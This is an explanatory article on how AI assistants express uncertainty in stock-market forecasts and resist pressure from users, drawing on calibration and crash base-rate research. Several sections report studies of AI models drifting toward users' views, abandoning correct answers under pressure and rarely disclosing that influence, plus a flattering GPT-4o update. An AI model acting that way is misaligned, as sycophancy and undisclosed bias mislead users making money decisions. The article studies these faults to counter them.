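People understand words like "likely" very differently, so an assistant that uses them instead of numbers may be misunderstood. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%, although all had agreed to the wording.

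In a 2014 study covering 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues found that readers of climate reports tended to interpret phrases such as "very likely" as closer to 50% than the reports' published definitions allowed. Readers interpreted the phrases more accurately when the numbers appeared beside them. An assistant can also put numbers beside its words, as in "a fall is less likely than a rise, with a chance of roughly one in three".

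*When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of ways to show a chatbot's confidence, notes that percentages can improve people's decisions but can also be hard to interpret and act on. It cites research in which people's trust in a chatbot depended heavily on exactly how it expressed uncertainty.

An assistant that expresses its uncertainty as a range seems to lose little of its users' trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in 2020 in five experiments, including one on the BBC News website. Numerical ranges made people see a figure as less certain, but reduced their trust in the figure and its source only slightly. Vague verbal statements that a figure was uncertain reduced trust more. These experiments mostly concerned facts such as the unemployment rate, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts.

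Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants for *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018). People rated advisers who said they were "not sure" less favorably than confident ones, but they did not mark advisers down for giving a range or a probability. When they had to choose between two advisers, they more often chose the one who gave uncertain advice. An assistant can apply this because it can be fairly confident about a range without knowing where in that range a stock index will end. "The index will probably be between 6,000 and 10,000" is better and more accurate than "I'm not sure, but maybe around 8,000".

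In 2014 Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues found that people take a precise number as a sign that the person who gave it is confident. That is often a reasonable inference about people, who tend to round when they guess. It fails for a language model, which can produce "7,864" as easily as "about 8,000". A user may take a forecast of 7,864 as the result of careful analysis when the last three digits are just a by-product of the arithmetic.

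### Why users trust chatbots too much

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge a chatbot's accuracy from its explanations. In two experiments, 301 people read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to multiple-choice or trivia questions and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the probability the model assigned to its answer, which users normally can't see.

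People generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. People were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. When one of each was picked at random, people's estimates were higher for the correct answer only about 59% of the time, compared with about 75% for the models' internal probabilities and 50% for guessing.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the wording and length of the explanations. People trusted an answer less when it began "I am not sure" than when it began "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare answer, but the extra text did not help them recognize errors. Four paragraphs on earnings, interest rates and AI spending could therefore make a guess about the market more persuasive without making it any better.

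Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates became more accurate, but their own answers to the questions did not. The models are now old and the questions had known answers, so the effects may differ in size for forecasts by current assistants. The problem could well be worse for forecasts, since a user can't look up next year's closing price.

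Matching words to internal confidence also wouldn't be enough for a market forecast. A model may assign a high probability to the words "the index will rise" because people often write them, which doesn't make a rise more likely. Asking the model how sure it is may not help either. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that models' confidence ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, reflected how committed they were to an answer more than whether it was correct. The confidence in a market answer should instead come from outside the model, from past returns and option prices.

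How an assistant displays its uncertainty also affects how people use its answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports an experiment in which marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them detect its errors. A single rating for the whole answer made people less confident in their own conclusions, which may be appropriate when the question is difficult. Marking uncertainty in how claims related to one another led people to click fewer links and search the web less, apparently because they relied on the markings instead.

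Long answers are also difficult because readers have to work out which of the many doubts matter for their purpose, as *U-Lens* (2026) describes. In an answer about the S&P 500, the main doubt is where the index will end up, and one clear range near the start expresses it better than a "may" or "could" in every sentence.

### Four replies to the same question

The table shows four ways an assistant might reply when a user asks where the S&P 500 will be in a year.

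| Type of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Point forecast | "I expect the S&P 500 to reach about 8,000 by next December, supported by strong earnings growth." |
| Refusal | "I can't predict the stock market." |
| Stock disclaimer | "Markets can go up or down, and past performance doesn't guarantee future results. Please consult a financial adviser." |
| Range with reasons | "Probably between about 6,000 and 10,000, with about a one-in-five chance that it ends up outside that range. It closed at 7,297 on December 4, 2026. I've assumed growth of about 6% a year, near the long-run average, and slightly larger swings than usual. There's a bit more than a one-in-three chance that it will be lower than it is now. Will you need the money within the next year or so?" |

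The point forecast is a reasonable guess because it is close to the middle of the range. But with volatility of 17%, the index has only about a 6% chance of finishing within 100 points of 8,000, and no other target would do much better. The user can't tell from the reply that the odds are this low. The reason given in the reply is also public, so it should already be reflected in the price.

The refusal is honest about the assistant's lack of an edge, but it leaves out useful facts the assistant knows, such as that the index rises in most years and that a 15% fall would be unremarkable. A user who gets no answer may rely on the last confident forecast they read.

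The disclaimer is true, but it would be equally true of any share index in any year. Financial rules may require some warnings, and an assistant can include them with an answer instead of giving them in place of one. An adviser can help with the user's circumstances, but probably can't predict the index any better than the assistant can.

The last reply is the only one that gives the user both a number and a fair idea of how much to trust it. The user can also challenge its assumptions. Someone who thinks 6% growth is too optimistic can ask for the range with 3%, which is only about 200 points lower at the bottom and about 300 lower at the top. The reply's main weakness is its length. If the user seems to want a quick answer, the first sentence and the chance of a fall would be enough.

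### When a wide range is useful

Many users will object that "6,000 to 10,000" is too wide to be useful. People do seem to dislike wide ranges. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster asked people to choose between a wide estimate that was correct and a narrow one that was slightly wrong. Most preferred the narrow one. That preference makes sense when a near miss is good enough, as it often is in conversation, but it is much more dangerous when someone is deciding how much money they can afford to lose.

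A user might have $20,000 in an index fund and need $18,000 of it for a house deposit in a year. With volatility of 20%, the chance that the index falls by more than 10% is about one in five. The user may well decide to move the money somewhere safer because the range of possible returns is so wide.

If the user wants a narrower range, the assistant can offer one with a lower chance of being right, for example by saying there is about an even chance that the index will finish between 6,800 and 8,900. It shouldn't narrow the range to sound more helpful while still calling it an 80% range.

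A range can also look uselessly wide and still be far too narrow. When GOBankingRates asked ChatGPT what $10,000 in shares of the chipmaker Nvidia would be worth in 2045, it answered between $38,000 and $164,000, which the article calls "a very wide range". These figures match steady growth of about 7% or 15% a year over 20 years, with no allowance for volatility. Assuming volatility of 40% a year, an 80% range with the same middle would run from about $8,000 to $780,000. An honest answer is that the investment could lose money or multiply many times over, and that nobody can narrow it down much further. The accountant quoted in the article recommends giving a range with probabilities and explicit assumptions, which would have shown that ChatGPT's range left out volatility.

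### Hedging what is known

An assistant that has learned to be careful about forecasts may also hedge things it knows or can calculate. "The S&P 500 may have closed at around 7,300" is a poor sentence if the assistant has just looked up the closing price. So is "fees could potentially reduce your returns", because fees certainly reduce returns and the assistant can calculate by how much. These hedges make it harder to see which parts of the answer are uncertain.

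The same applies to events that are very likely but not certain, such as the interest-rate rise that traders expected from the Fed in December 2026. The number of further rises in 2027 was much less certain. Xinhua reports that futures prices implied three rises before an employment report and two after it. An assistant should state the first forecast with confidence and the second with caution, even if the user asks about both in the same sentence.

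A range can also be too wide. If an assistant gave an 80% chance of the index finishing between 3,000 and 15,000, it would almost never be wrong, but it would be as badly calibrated as the finance chiefs whose ranges were too narrow. The user would also think shares are much riskier than they are, and might therefore keep long-term savings in cash.

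## Why assistants drift toward the user's forecast

Suppose an assistant tells a user that the S&P 500 will probably be between 6,000 and 10,000 in a year. The user replies that it will be above 9,000, then repeats this more forcefully. A few messages later, the assistant is explaining why 9,000 is a realistic target, even though the user has offered no evidence.

Three faults can cause this drift. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. An optimistic lean makes its forecasts too high whatever the user thinks. Extrapolation makes it expect recent price movements to continue. If a bullish user writes after a rally, all three push the forecast up. If the user is bearish, sycophancy pulls the forecast down while an optimistic lean still pushes it up, which makes the two easier to tell apart.

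### Replies to investors on Reddit

In *Do AI Assistants Reinforce Investor Beliefs?*, Balasubramaniam, Sabat and Ray (2025) studied 15,206 posts from wallstreetbets, a Reddit forum where private investors argue about shares. The posts dated from 2013 to 2022, and each made a case about one company and had at least one reply from another person. The researchers had an AI model reply to the same posts.

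Researchers measured how bullish a conversation was by showing it to a language model and asking whether the share was more likely to rise or fall soon. The score was the probability the model gave to a rise. The posts alone averaged 0.63. Human replies lowered this by about 0.23 and AI replies raised it by about 0.03, a gap of about 0.26.

Most of the gap came from the human commenters' skepticism, not from optimism that the AI added. The study doesn't show which replies were closer to the truth, and wallstreetbets commenters may be unusually harsh. Even so, an assistant that makes a stranger's argument for buying a share sound slightly better is a poor check on that argument.

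The AI was also more bullish than people when the post was bearish, by 0.10 or 0.13 depending on which model did the scoring. Sycophancy can't explain this, because an AI that merely agreed with bearish users would have been more bearish than the human commenters. But sycophancy may explain part of the overall gap. In a repeat of the test with GPT-4o mini on 2,000 posts, the gap was 0.56 on bullish posts and 0.17 on bearish ones. If the AI's optimistic lean adds equally to both gaps, and agreement with the user widens the bullish gap by as much as it narrows the bearish one, the lean accounts for about 0.37 and agreement for about 0.20. This split is rough, and GPT-4o mini was scoring its own replies.

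Balasubramaniam and colleagues describe how the faults combine with a simple formula, in which each view is a probability that the share will rise:

view = (1 − τ) × default + τ × user's view

reply = 0.5 + (view − 0.5) / (1 − γ)

Here τ is how far the assistant defers to the user, and γ is how decisively it writes. Suppose its default is 0.8, τ is 0.5 and γ is 0.2. A bearish user at 0.3 gets a mildly bullish reply of 0.56. A bullish user at 0.9 gets a reply of 0.94, which is more bullish than the user's own view.

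The main model in the study was Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2023. Its developer trained a base model, which only continues text, to follow instructions. By one measure, the base model's replies were on average 0.02 more bullish than people's, while the instruction-tuned model's were 0.11 more bullish. The tuned model also used words such as "clearly" and "definitely" about three times as often. Telling it that it was a professional investor reduced the 0.26 gap by 14%. Current assistants are far more capable, so their gaps could be much smaller or larger.

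### Extrapolating from past returns

An assistant can also be too optimistic when no user has expressed a view. In *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o ten years of monthly returns for an unnamed share and asked it to forecast the next month's return. Its 485 forecasts averaged 2.0%, while the past returns averaged 1.4% and the shares went on to earn 1.1%. When asked for the average monthly return over the next ten years, GPT-4o gave answers averaging 4.1%, which would multiply an investment more than 120-fold.

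They also had GPT-4o rank ten shares by their likely return over the next week, using the past twelve weeks of returns. The sets of shares came from 1,283 online contests, so the researchers could compare its rankings with people's. People and GPT-4o both favored recent winners, but GPT-4o did so more strongly. It gave the latest week more than ten times as much weight as the week before. Actual returns tended to reverse slightly, so favoring recent winners made its rankings worse.

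GPT-4o did not seem to be detecting real trends. In another test, Chen and colleagues created artificial market returns that tended either to continue or to reverse from month to month. GPT-4o gave the latest month a weight of 6.6 when returns strongly persisted and 5.9 when they strongly reversed, although a good forecaster would have predicted a reversal in the second case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro extrapolated from real market returns in much the same way.

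Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases*, which summarizes a talk by Green, notes that the models showed biases about stock returns even though they could explain the research on them. GPT-4o's 80% ranges contained the actual return 69% of the time. A simple calculation, taking the 10th and 90th percentiles of the returns in the prompt, would have raised that to 78%.

Newer models vary more. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put 15 models in a simulated market where six participants forecast the price of an asset worth 60. The price depended on their forecasts:

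price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

In one market where forecasts move the price, the price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and about 98 if everyone forecasts 100. Some models stayed near 60 in groups, while groups of other models produced bubbles in which the price rose above 300. Some advanced models that stayed near 60 among copies of themselves began to follow trends when the other participants did. Following the other participants can be sensible in such a market, but following a user's forecast in a conversation would be a mistake, because one user's belief in a rally doesn't make the rally more likely.

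### Contradiction and personal preferences

Models can be sycophantic even when the user makes no argument. In *The Price of Agreement*, Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on questions with definite answers about company accounts. They told the models that their answers were wrong, sometimes suggesting a wrong answer as well. In a separate test, they gave the models invented information about the user's beliefs, preferences and past behavior that pointed toward a wrong answer. The table shows how often five of the models were correct.

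| Model | No pressure | User rejects the answer | User suggests a wrong answer | User's preferences favor a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 87% | 91% | 87% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89% | 83% | 69% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 72% | 45% | 62% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83% | 71% | 71% | 24% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 79% | 72% | 66% | 32% |

Most models held up fairly well when contradicted, although Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost almost half its accuracy when the user suggested a wrong answer. Preferences reduced most models' accuracy more. (Zhao and colleagues report two figures for Sonnet 4.5 in the last column, 62% and 45%.) Neutral information had little effect, so prompt length wasn't the cause. The models also tended not to mention the influence, and GPT-5.2 did so in only about a quarter of its answers.

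The result was less uniform on harder tasks, in which models had to search company filings. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy was 66% with preferences in the prompt and 65% without them, but it fell to 54% when the same kind of information came from a memory tool. Many assistants now remember earlier conversations, so a user who once mentioned being "all in on tech" might get a more optimistic forecast months later without knowing why.

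Some of the lost accuracy returned when a separate AI model removed biased information from the main model's input. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on the simpler questions rose from 24% to 61%, still well below the original 83%.

### How training rewards agreement

Developers usually train assistants partly on people's judgments. Raters choose between two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and further training makes the assistant more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one, and that reward models sometimes scored such answers higher too.

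Even a slight preference can have a large effect. In the usual model of such choices, if raters prefer agreeable answers 55% of the time, those answers have a reward advantage of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. Fully optimized training then multiplies their odds by

e^(0.20 / β)

where β limits how far the assistant moves from its earlier behavior. With β at 0.1, even odds become about 7.4 to 1. The assistant would then agree 88% of the time, although raters preferred agreement only 55% of the time. Real training is less tidy, and developers can reward accuracy as well.

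In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and users shared examples of it praising bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. Some testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it.

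User ratings are especially unsuitable for judging market forecasts. A user who asks about next December usually rates the answer today, so the rating can reflect how the forecast sounds but not its accuracy.

Ratings explain only part of the drift. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the instruction-tuned models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Even the base models sided with the user's opinion about 72% of the time when choosing between two positions, perhaps because text that opens with an opinion tends to go on to support it.

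These models had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and commercial developers may use quite different methods. The GPT-4o update shows that rewarding a model for users' approval can make sycophancy much worse, but removing that reward would probably not eliminate it.

Agreement may not depend on pleasing the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added a wrong answer to factual questions and varied whom they attributed it to. Four leading models were more likely to adopt the answer when it was attributed to a credible outside source than to the user. They were also about as likely to adopt the user's answer when only a private grader would see their reply as when the user would. This suggests that models give too much weight to claims in general. If so, a user's confident forecast may influence an assistant much as a piece of data would.

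### Sycophancy in models from 2026

Shapira and colleagues found large differences between models from the same company. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggested answer 21% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 did 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, the rates rose to 27% and 98%. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 was often wrong to ignore them. A low sycophancy score can therefore reflect stubbornness rather than good judgment of evidence.

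Anthropic reported that sycophancy in Sonnet 5 was "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, while excessively discouraging or moralizing replies became slightly more common. The 78% figure is compatible with this report, since Shapira and colleagues did not test the older model, but it shows that an improved model may still give in to users easily on some tests.

Results for Google's models are similarly mixed. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, challenged the models' correct answers to very hard academic questions. The small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite abandoned 70% of them, compared with 7.5% for Gemini 4.0 Argon. But on another set of questions, Argon abandoned 8.5% of its correct answers, only slightly less than Gemini 3.5 Flash at 9.4%. None of these tests involved market forecasts, where the pressure to agree may be harder to resist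 because no one can yet prove the user wrong.

### Countermeasures

The simplest remedy is to tell the assistant not to be sycophantic, as developers' published rules already do, but this doesn't work reliably. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) tested two older models by giving them both sides of 60 disputes and varying which side belonged to the user. GPT-4.1 usually favored the user. When told not to, it became biased against the user.

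**Forecasting before reading the user's view.** Christian and Mazor had more success reducing bias when they gave each model the verdict of a fresh copy that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 followed the copy's verdict 79% of the time. Its bias shrank but did not disappear, because the model was more likely to follow verdicts that favored the user.

For a market question, a developer could ask a fresh copy of the assistant for a range without passing on the user's message. The question should also leave out the user's target of 9,000. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites research in which stronger GPT models stayed anchored to numbers despite instructions to ignore them. The assistant can then use the range to work out the chance of finishing above 9,000.

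In 1984 Charles Lord and colleagues found that asking people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than asking them to be fair. The evidence for language models is weaker. In the closest test, Chen and colleagues told GPT-4o that investors tend to extrapolate and asked it to consider whether recent returns might reverse. The weight it put on the latest month fell by about a third, from 9.17 to 6.21. A general instruction to avoid human biases had less effect. An assistant should therefore name the specific error it might be making, but it shouldn't assume that writing a counterargument has corrected its forecast.

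Assistants should change an answer only when they get new evidence. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites a study in which ten models, tested on seven tasks, changed an average of 46% of their answers when asked just that question. The question contains no evidence, so it is a reason to check an answer but not to change it.

Training models to resist pressure from users can make them ignore real evidence too. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small models to keep correct answers when users objected. On one fact-checking task, a Llama model gave way 33 percentage points less often, but was also about 50 points less likely to correct a mistake when given good evidence. Training models both to resist objections and to correct mistakes helped but did not fully solve the problem.

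An assistant can check whether a message would change its estimate if a stranger with no stake in the answer had sent it. Developers can look for predictable drift over many conversations. A sound forecast should be a martingale, like Samuelson's futures price, meaning that its expected future value equals its current value. If the user's opinion alone predicts which way the assistant's estimate will move, the assistant is responding to something other than evidence. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same test to questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket, but looks for the opposite fault, in which a model's reasoning entrenches what it already believed.

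An assistant can keep its earlier number in view when a user disagrees. Bui had Gemini models privately record their main claims, evidence and confidence before reading the user's response, then check any specific objection against that record. In a test with reports and calculations, mistaken criticism led models to spoil 55% of their correct work without the record and 12% with it. They fixed 92% of real errors with the record, compared with 96% without it.

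The timing mattered a great deal, since models that wrote the same record after reading the criticism still spoiled 45% of their correct work. Leaving out the confidence figures was almost as bad, at 43%. This is the best direct evidence for any of the four methods, although it comes only from Gemini models and simulated users. The method also has a drawback when the original answer is a guess. On some financial questions, smaller models kept their wrong calculations after users gave them useful hints. An assistant should therefore record both its forecast and how it reached it, so that it can see which part a new fact would change.

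### A user who pushes back

Suppose a user writes in early December 2026, "The S&P 500 will be above 9,000 in a year, right?" The assistant finds that the index is at about 7,300 and assumes growth of 6% a year and volatility of 20%. Under those assumptions, the chance of finishing above 9,000 is about 23%, so the assistant replies that this could happen but the odds are a bit less than one in four. It keeps a record of the inputs and the result.

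Suppose a user says, "I've put everything into this, and you're being so negative." The assistant should keep its estimate at 23%, because this message is not evidence about where the index is going. The message does suggest that the user may not be able to afford a loss, so the assistant should respond kindly and ask when they will need the money.

A user might say, "I've worked in finance for 20 years, and a top strategist has a target of 9,000." The user's experience doesn't show how accurate their forecasts have been, and the strategist's target is weak evidence. Suppose the strategist predicts a large rise in 90% of the years when the market does rise that much and in 85% of the years when it doesn't. The assistant should then multiply its odds of a finish above 9,000 by 0.90 / 0.85, which raises the probability from 23% to 24%. Even that increase is probably too large, because the target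 is public. The assistant should keep its estimate and explain that a long record of dated forecasts that beat market prices would be stronger evidence.

*"Your figures are out of date. The index jumped 4% this morning."* This is new evidence if true. The assistant should look up the price instead of taking the user's word for it, since Shapira and colleagues found that a user's report of a lookup result swayed most models nearly as much as the result itself. If the index is now at 7,590, the assistant should say that the user was right about the jump and that the same calculation now gives a 29% chance of finishing above 9,000. It doesn't need to assess the news behind the jump, because the new price should already reflect it.

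If the user says, "So it's taking off, and now you agree with me," the assistant should keep its estimate at 29%. That estimate already includes the morning's rise, and raising it again because the index has been going up would be extrapolation. The assistant can say that the jump improved the odds but that a finish below 9,000 is still more than twice as likely as one above it.

An assistant that raised its estimate by ten percentage points after each of the three messages without new evidence would have ended at about 59%, telling the user that 9,000 was more likely than not. If the true chance were 29%, that forecast would have an expected Brier score of about 0.30, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Each increase might have seemed like a reasonable compromise at the time, so the assistant should compare its latest estimate with its first and be able to name the evidence that explains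 the difference.

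## Answering a confident prediction of collapse

A frightened user can also put pressure on an assistant's forecast. In early December 2026, a user might write, "The AI bubble has burst and the market will halve by June. The dollar is finished and the banks are next. I'm selling everything on Monday." The user is predicting a crash, hyperinflation and a failure of the banking system, which have very different odds and call for different precautions. Selling shares for cash protects against a crash, but cash is one of the worst things to hold if the dollar loses its value.

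The assistant can start with how often collapses like the one predicted have happened. If it just agrees that things look bad, it endorses a forecast it can't support, and replying that people are always predicting crashes mocks a fear that sometimes comes true.

### How often share markets crash

Investors call a fall of 10% from the last high a correction and a fall of 20% a bear market. The S&P 500 has had a correction about once every two years since the Second World War. Morningstar (2021) counts 18 American bear markets in 150 years, after adjusting for inflation. Morningstar's *What We've Learned From 150 Years of Stock Market Crashes* adds a 19th, a 28.5% fall that began in December 2021.

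| Fall from the last high | How often in the United States | Chance that one begins in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | About once every two years | About 40% |
| 20% or more | About once every eight years | About 12% |
| More than 50% | Four times in 150 years | About 3% |

The last column assumes that falls happen at random and at a steady rate, which is only roughly true. The table implies that about one correction in four has deepened into a bear market, and about one bear market in five has deepened into a loss of more than half. A user who sees a 10% fall as the start of a crash could therefore be right, but usually won't be.

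Very large falls have mostly been slow. Morningstar gives these dates for the four worst, again after inflation:

| Peak | Bottom | Fall | Back at the old peak | Years from peak to recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1911 | December 1920 | 51% | December 1924 | 13.5 |
| August 1929 | May 1932 | 79% | November 1936 | 7.3 |
| December 1972 | September 1974 | 52% | June 1983 | 10.5 |
| August 2000 | February 2009 | 54% | May 2013 | 12.8 |

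Even the quickest of these falls took 21 months to reach the bottom. The American market has not halved in any of the roughly 300 calendar half-years since 1871, though it lost about 45% in the second half of 1931 and again in the first half of 1932. When something has not happened in n tries, statisticians often use 3/n as a rough upper limit on its probability in each try. Here that is 1%, so "about 1%" is a reasonable answer to someone who expects a halving by June.

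Ordinary bear markets end sooner. Since 1926, the market has taken an average of 37 months to make up its losses, according to Morningstar's *beautiful chart that busts 3 stock market myths*. The longest recovery took more than 12 years and ended in 1945. The date in the table is earlier, 1936, probably because consumer prices fell during the Depression, so shares regained their purchasing power before their dollar value.

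### Markets that took decades to recover

American history gives too optimistic a picture because the United States has been one of the most successful markets. Japan's Nikkei index peaked at the end of 1989 and did not pass that level until February 2024, although with dividends investors would have broken even somewhat sooner. The main Greek index peaked in 1999 and was still far below that level 25 years later. Investors in Russia in 1917 and in China in 1949 lost everything when revolutionary governments took over. An assistant therefore shouldn't promise that "the market always comes back", especially to someone who holds only one country's shares.

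Goetzmann and Kim (2018), in *Negative Bubbles*, studied crashes in 101 markets between 1692 and 2015. Markets typically rose after extremely large yearly falls, but not after smaller ones, and survivorship bias did not seem to explain the pattern. The worst crashes have therefore usually been bad times to sell, but an assistant can't offer the same reassurance after a 10% fall.

### Hyperinflation and bank failures

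Economists often define hyperinflation as prices rising by at least 50% a month, a threshold that Phillip Cagan proposed in 1956. At that rate, prices rise about 130-fold in a year. In 2012 Steve Hanke and Nicholas Krus listed 56 episodes around the world, none of them in the United States. Many followed wars, revolutions or the collapse of a government's finances.

Bond prices provide a second check. On December 4, ten-year US government bonds yielded 5.02%, according to Xinhua. Suppose investors expect ordinary inflation of 3%, think hyperinflation would make the bonds worthless, and want only to keep their purchasing power. They would accept this yield if the yearly chance of hyperinflation, p, satisfied

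(1 − p) × 1.0502 = 1.03

which gives a p of about 1.9%. Most investors also want some real return, so they probably think the chance is much smaller. The calculation is rough because some institutions hold these bonds for safety or to meet regulations, and accept a lower yield. The user may also really be worried about inflation of 6% or 8%, which is far more plausible and would still do serious damage to cash savings.

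The fear about banks started on November 16, when customers of several large American banks had trouble reaching their accounts, and by the next day a rumor of a 90-day blackout had gone viral (Ro, 2026, *Dear Diary, November 2026 has been brutal*). An assistant should confirm that the outages happened and say that they are not evidence of a coming collapse. It can add that the US government insures deposits up to $250,000 per person at each insured bank. Some cash at home and an account at a second bank would cover a short outage and cost very little, so the user can decide on them without a forecast.

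### Why crashes seem more likely than they are

Since 1989, Robert Shiller's surveys have asked wealthy individuals and professional investors to estimate the chance of a "catastrophic" crash, like those of October 1929 and October 1987, within six months. In *Emotions and Subjective Crash Beliefs*, Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller (2024) analyzed 16,214 responses. The average estimate was 19.3%, while the historical frequency was at most 1.7%. If 19.3% were right, there would have been almost ten such crashes between 1996 and 2020. In that time the Dow had one daily fall as large as that of October 28, 1929, on March 16, 2020.

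The historical figure is uncertain because it rests on two crashes in 59 years. A few very high answers also pull up the average, and the median in an earlier version of the study was 10%, according to NBER's *Why So Many Investors Believe Trouble Lies Ahead*. But option prices also implied a much lower risk. The implied chance of a fall of at least 15% over six months averaged 6.2%, and such a fall should be more likely than a catastrophic crash.

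The question's alarming wording doesn't seem to explain the high estimates. *Crash Beliefs From Investor Surveys* (Goetzmann, Kim and Shiller, 2016) reports that answers hardly changed when 500 people online were given milder versions. Emotion seems to matter more. People whose written comments expressed strong negative feelings gave higher estimates, as did people who had recently had an earthquake nearby, even though an earthquake gave them no information about shares. Estimates were also higher after the financial press drew attention to bad market news.

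People who gave high estimates were more inclined to sell, so an exaggerated estimate could lose them money. An assistant still shouldn't tell users they are only being emotional. A pattern across thousands of people doesn't show why one person is worried, and a frightened person can have a good argument.

### What steep price rises predict

The usual argument for a crash in 2026 is that AI shares have risen too far. Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this kind of argument in *Bubbles for Fama* (2018), using American industries from 1928 to 2012. They found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. In 21 of them, the shares then fell by 40% or more within two years.

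The chance of a crash rose with the size of the run-up. It was 20% for industries that had beaten the market by 50 points, 53% at 100 points and 80% at 150 points. People who worry about steep rises therefore have a point. But the average return after a run-up was about the same as the market's, because the industries that didn't crash did so well. Over the next two years, the 21 that crashed lost an average of 42% and the other 19 gained 46%:

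(21 × −42% + 19 × 46%) / 40 ≈ 0%

A return of zero was still poor, since safe government bills earned about 10% over the same periods. Selling would have paid off on average, although 40 cases from a handful of booms are too few to rely on. Sellers would also have needed patience, because in the cases that ended in a crash, prices rose another 30% on average before they peaked. Computer hardware shares met the test in March 1999 and more than doubled over the next 17 months.

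Some features helped to distinguish the run-ups that ended in crashes from the rest, including rising volatility, heavy issuance of new shares and unusually large gains among young companies. An assistant that can look these up can give a more informative answer than "it's a bubble" or "it isn't".

The evidence for a crash is weaker when a user extends the argument to the whole market. PBS's *With market bubbles, what goes up doesn't always come down* describes research on 42 national markets, in which prices that had doubled within three years lost those gains only about 10% of the time. AI companies make up a large part of the S&P 500, so a crash in their shares would hurt the index badly, but an assistant shouldn't quote the 53% figure for the index.

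### How repeated forecasts come true

If there is a 10% chance of a crash each year, someone who predicts one every year for ten years has a good chance of being right at least once:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

If a crash happens in one year out of ten, someone who predicts a crash every year will be wrong nine times in ten on average, and being right the other time takes no skill. The record can still look impressive afterwards, because people remember who "called" a crash and forget the earlier warnings. Scoring every forecast solves this problem. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance of a crash each year would have an expected Brier score of 0.73, compared with 0.09 for someone who always said 10% (lower is better).

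Shiller warned in December 1996 that American shares were overpriced, but prices then doubled and fell only much later, as Greenwood and colleagues note. The fall was severe, but even at its low in October 2002 the S&P 500 was higher than when he gave the warning. In March 2009, more than twelve years after the warning, the index dropped to about a tenth below its December 1996 level.

Jeremy Grantham, a co-founder of the investment firm GMO, called the market an epic bubble in January 2021, when the S&P 500 was at about 3,700. A year later, with the index near 4,480, he said it would probably fall to around 2,500. An investor who sold on this second warning could have bought back 20% cheaper that October, when the index fell to about 3,580. If they had held out for 2,500, they would still have been waiting on December 4, 2026, when the index was 63% above where they sold.

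Waiting is expensive even if a crash does come. Suppose shares return 7% more than cash in every year without a crash, and the crash, when it comes, is a 30% fall. After n years, it brings the price back only to where the seller got out if

1.07ⁿ × 0.70 = 1

so n is about 5.3. With a 10% yearly chance, a crash comes within five years only 41% of the time.

Bearish forecasters can still be right about the danger when they get the date wrong. If heavy borrowing doubles the yearly chance of a crash from 10% to 20%, a forecaster who notices this has found something important, but there will still be no crash in four years out of five. An assistant should therefore ask what has become more fragile, and treat a good answer as a reason to review the user's risks, even if it does little to show when a crash will come.

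### The fall of autumn 2026

The S&P 500 peaked on October 6, 2026. By November 2, it was down 4% and the Nasdaq was down 10%, according to Econbrowser's *Nasdaq Correction* (2026). The S&P 500 lost 4.4% on November 5. It lost 8.6% in the week ending November 20, which left it at about 6,910, 11.6% below its high.

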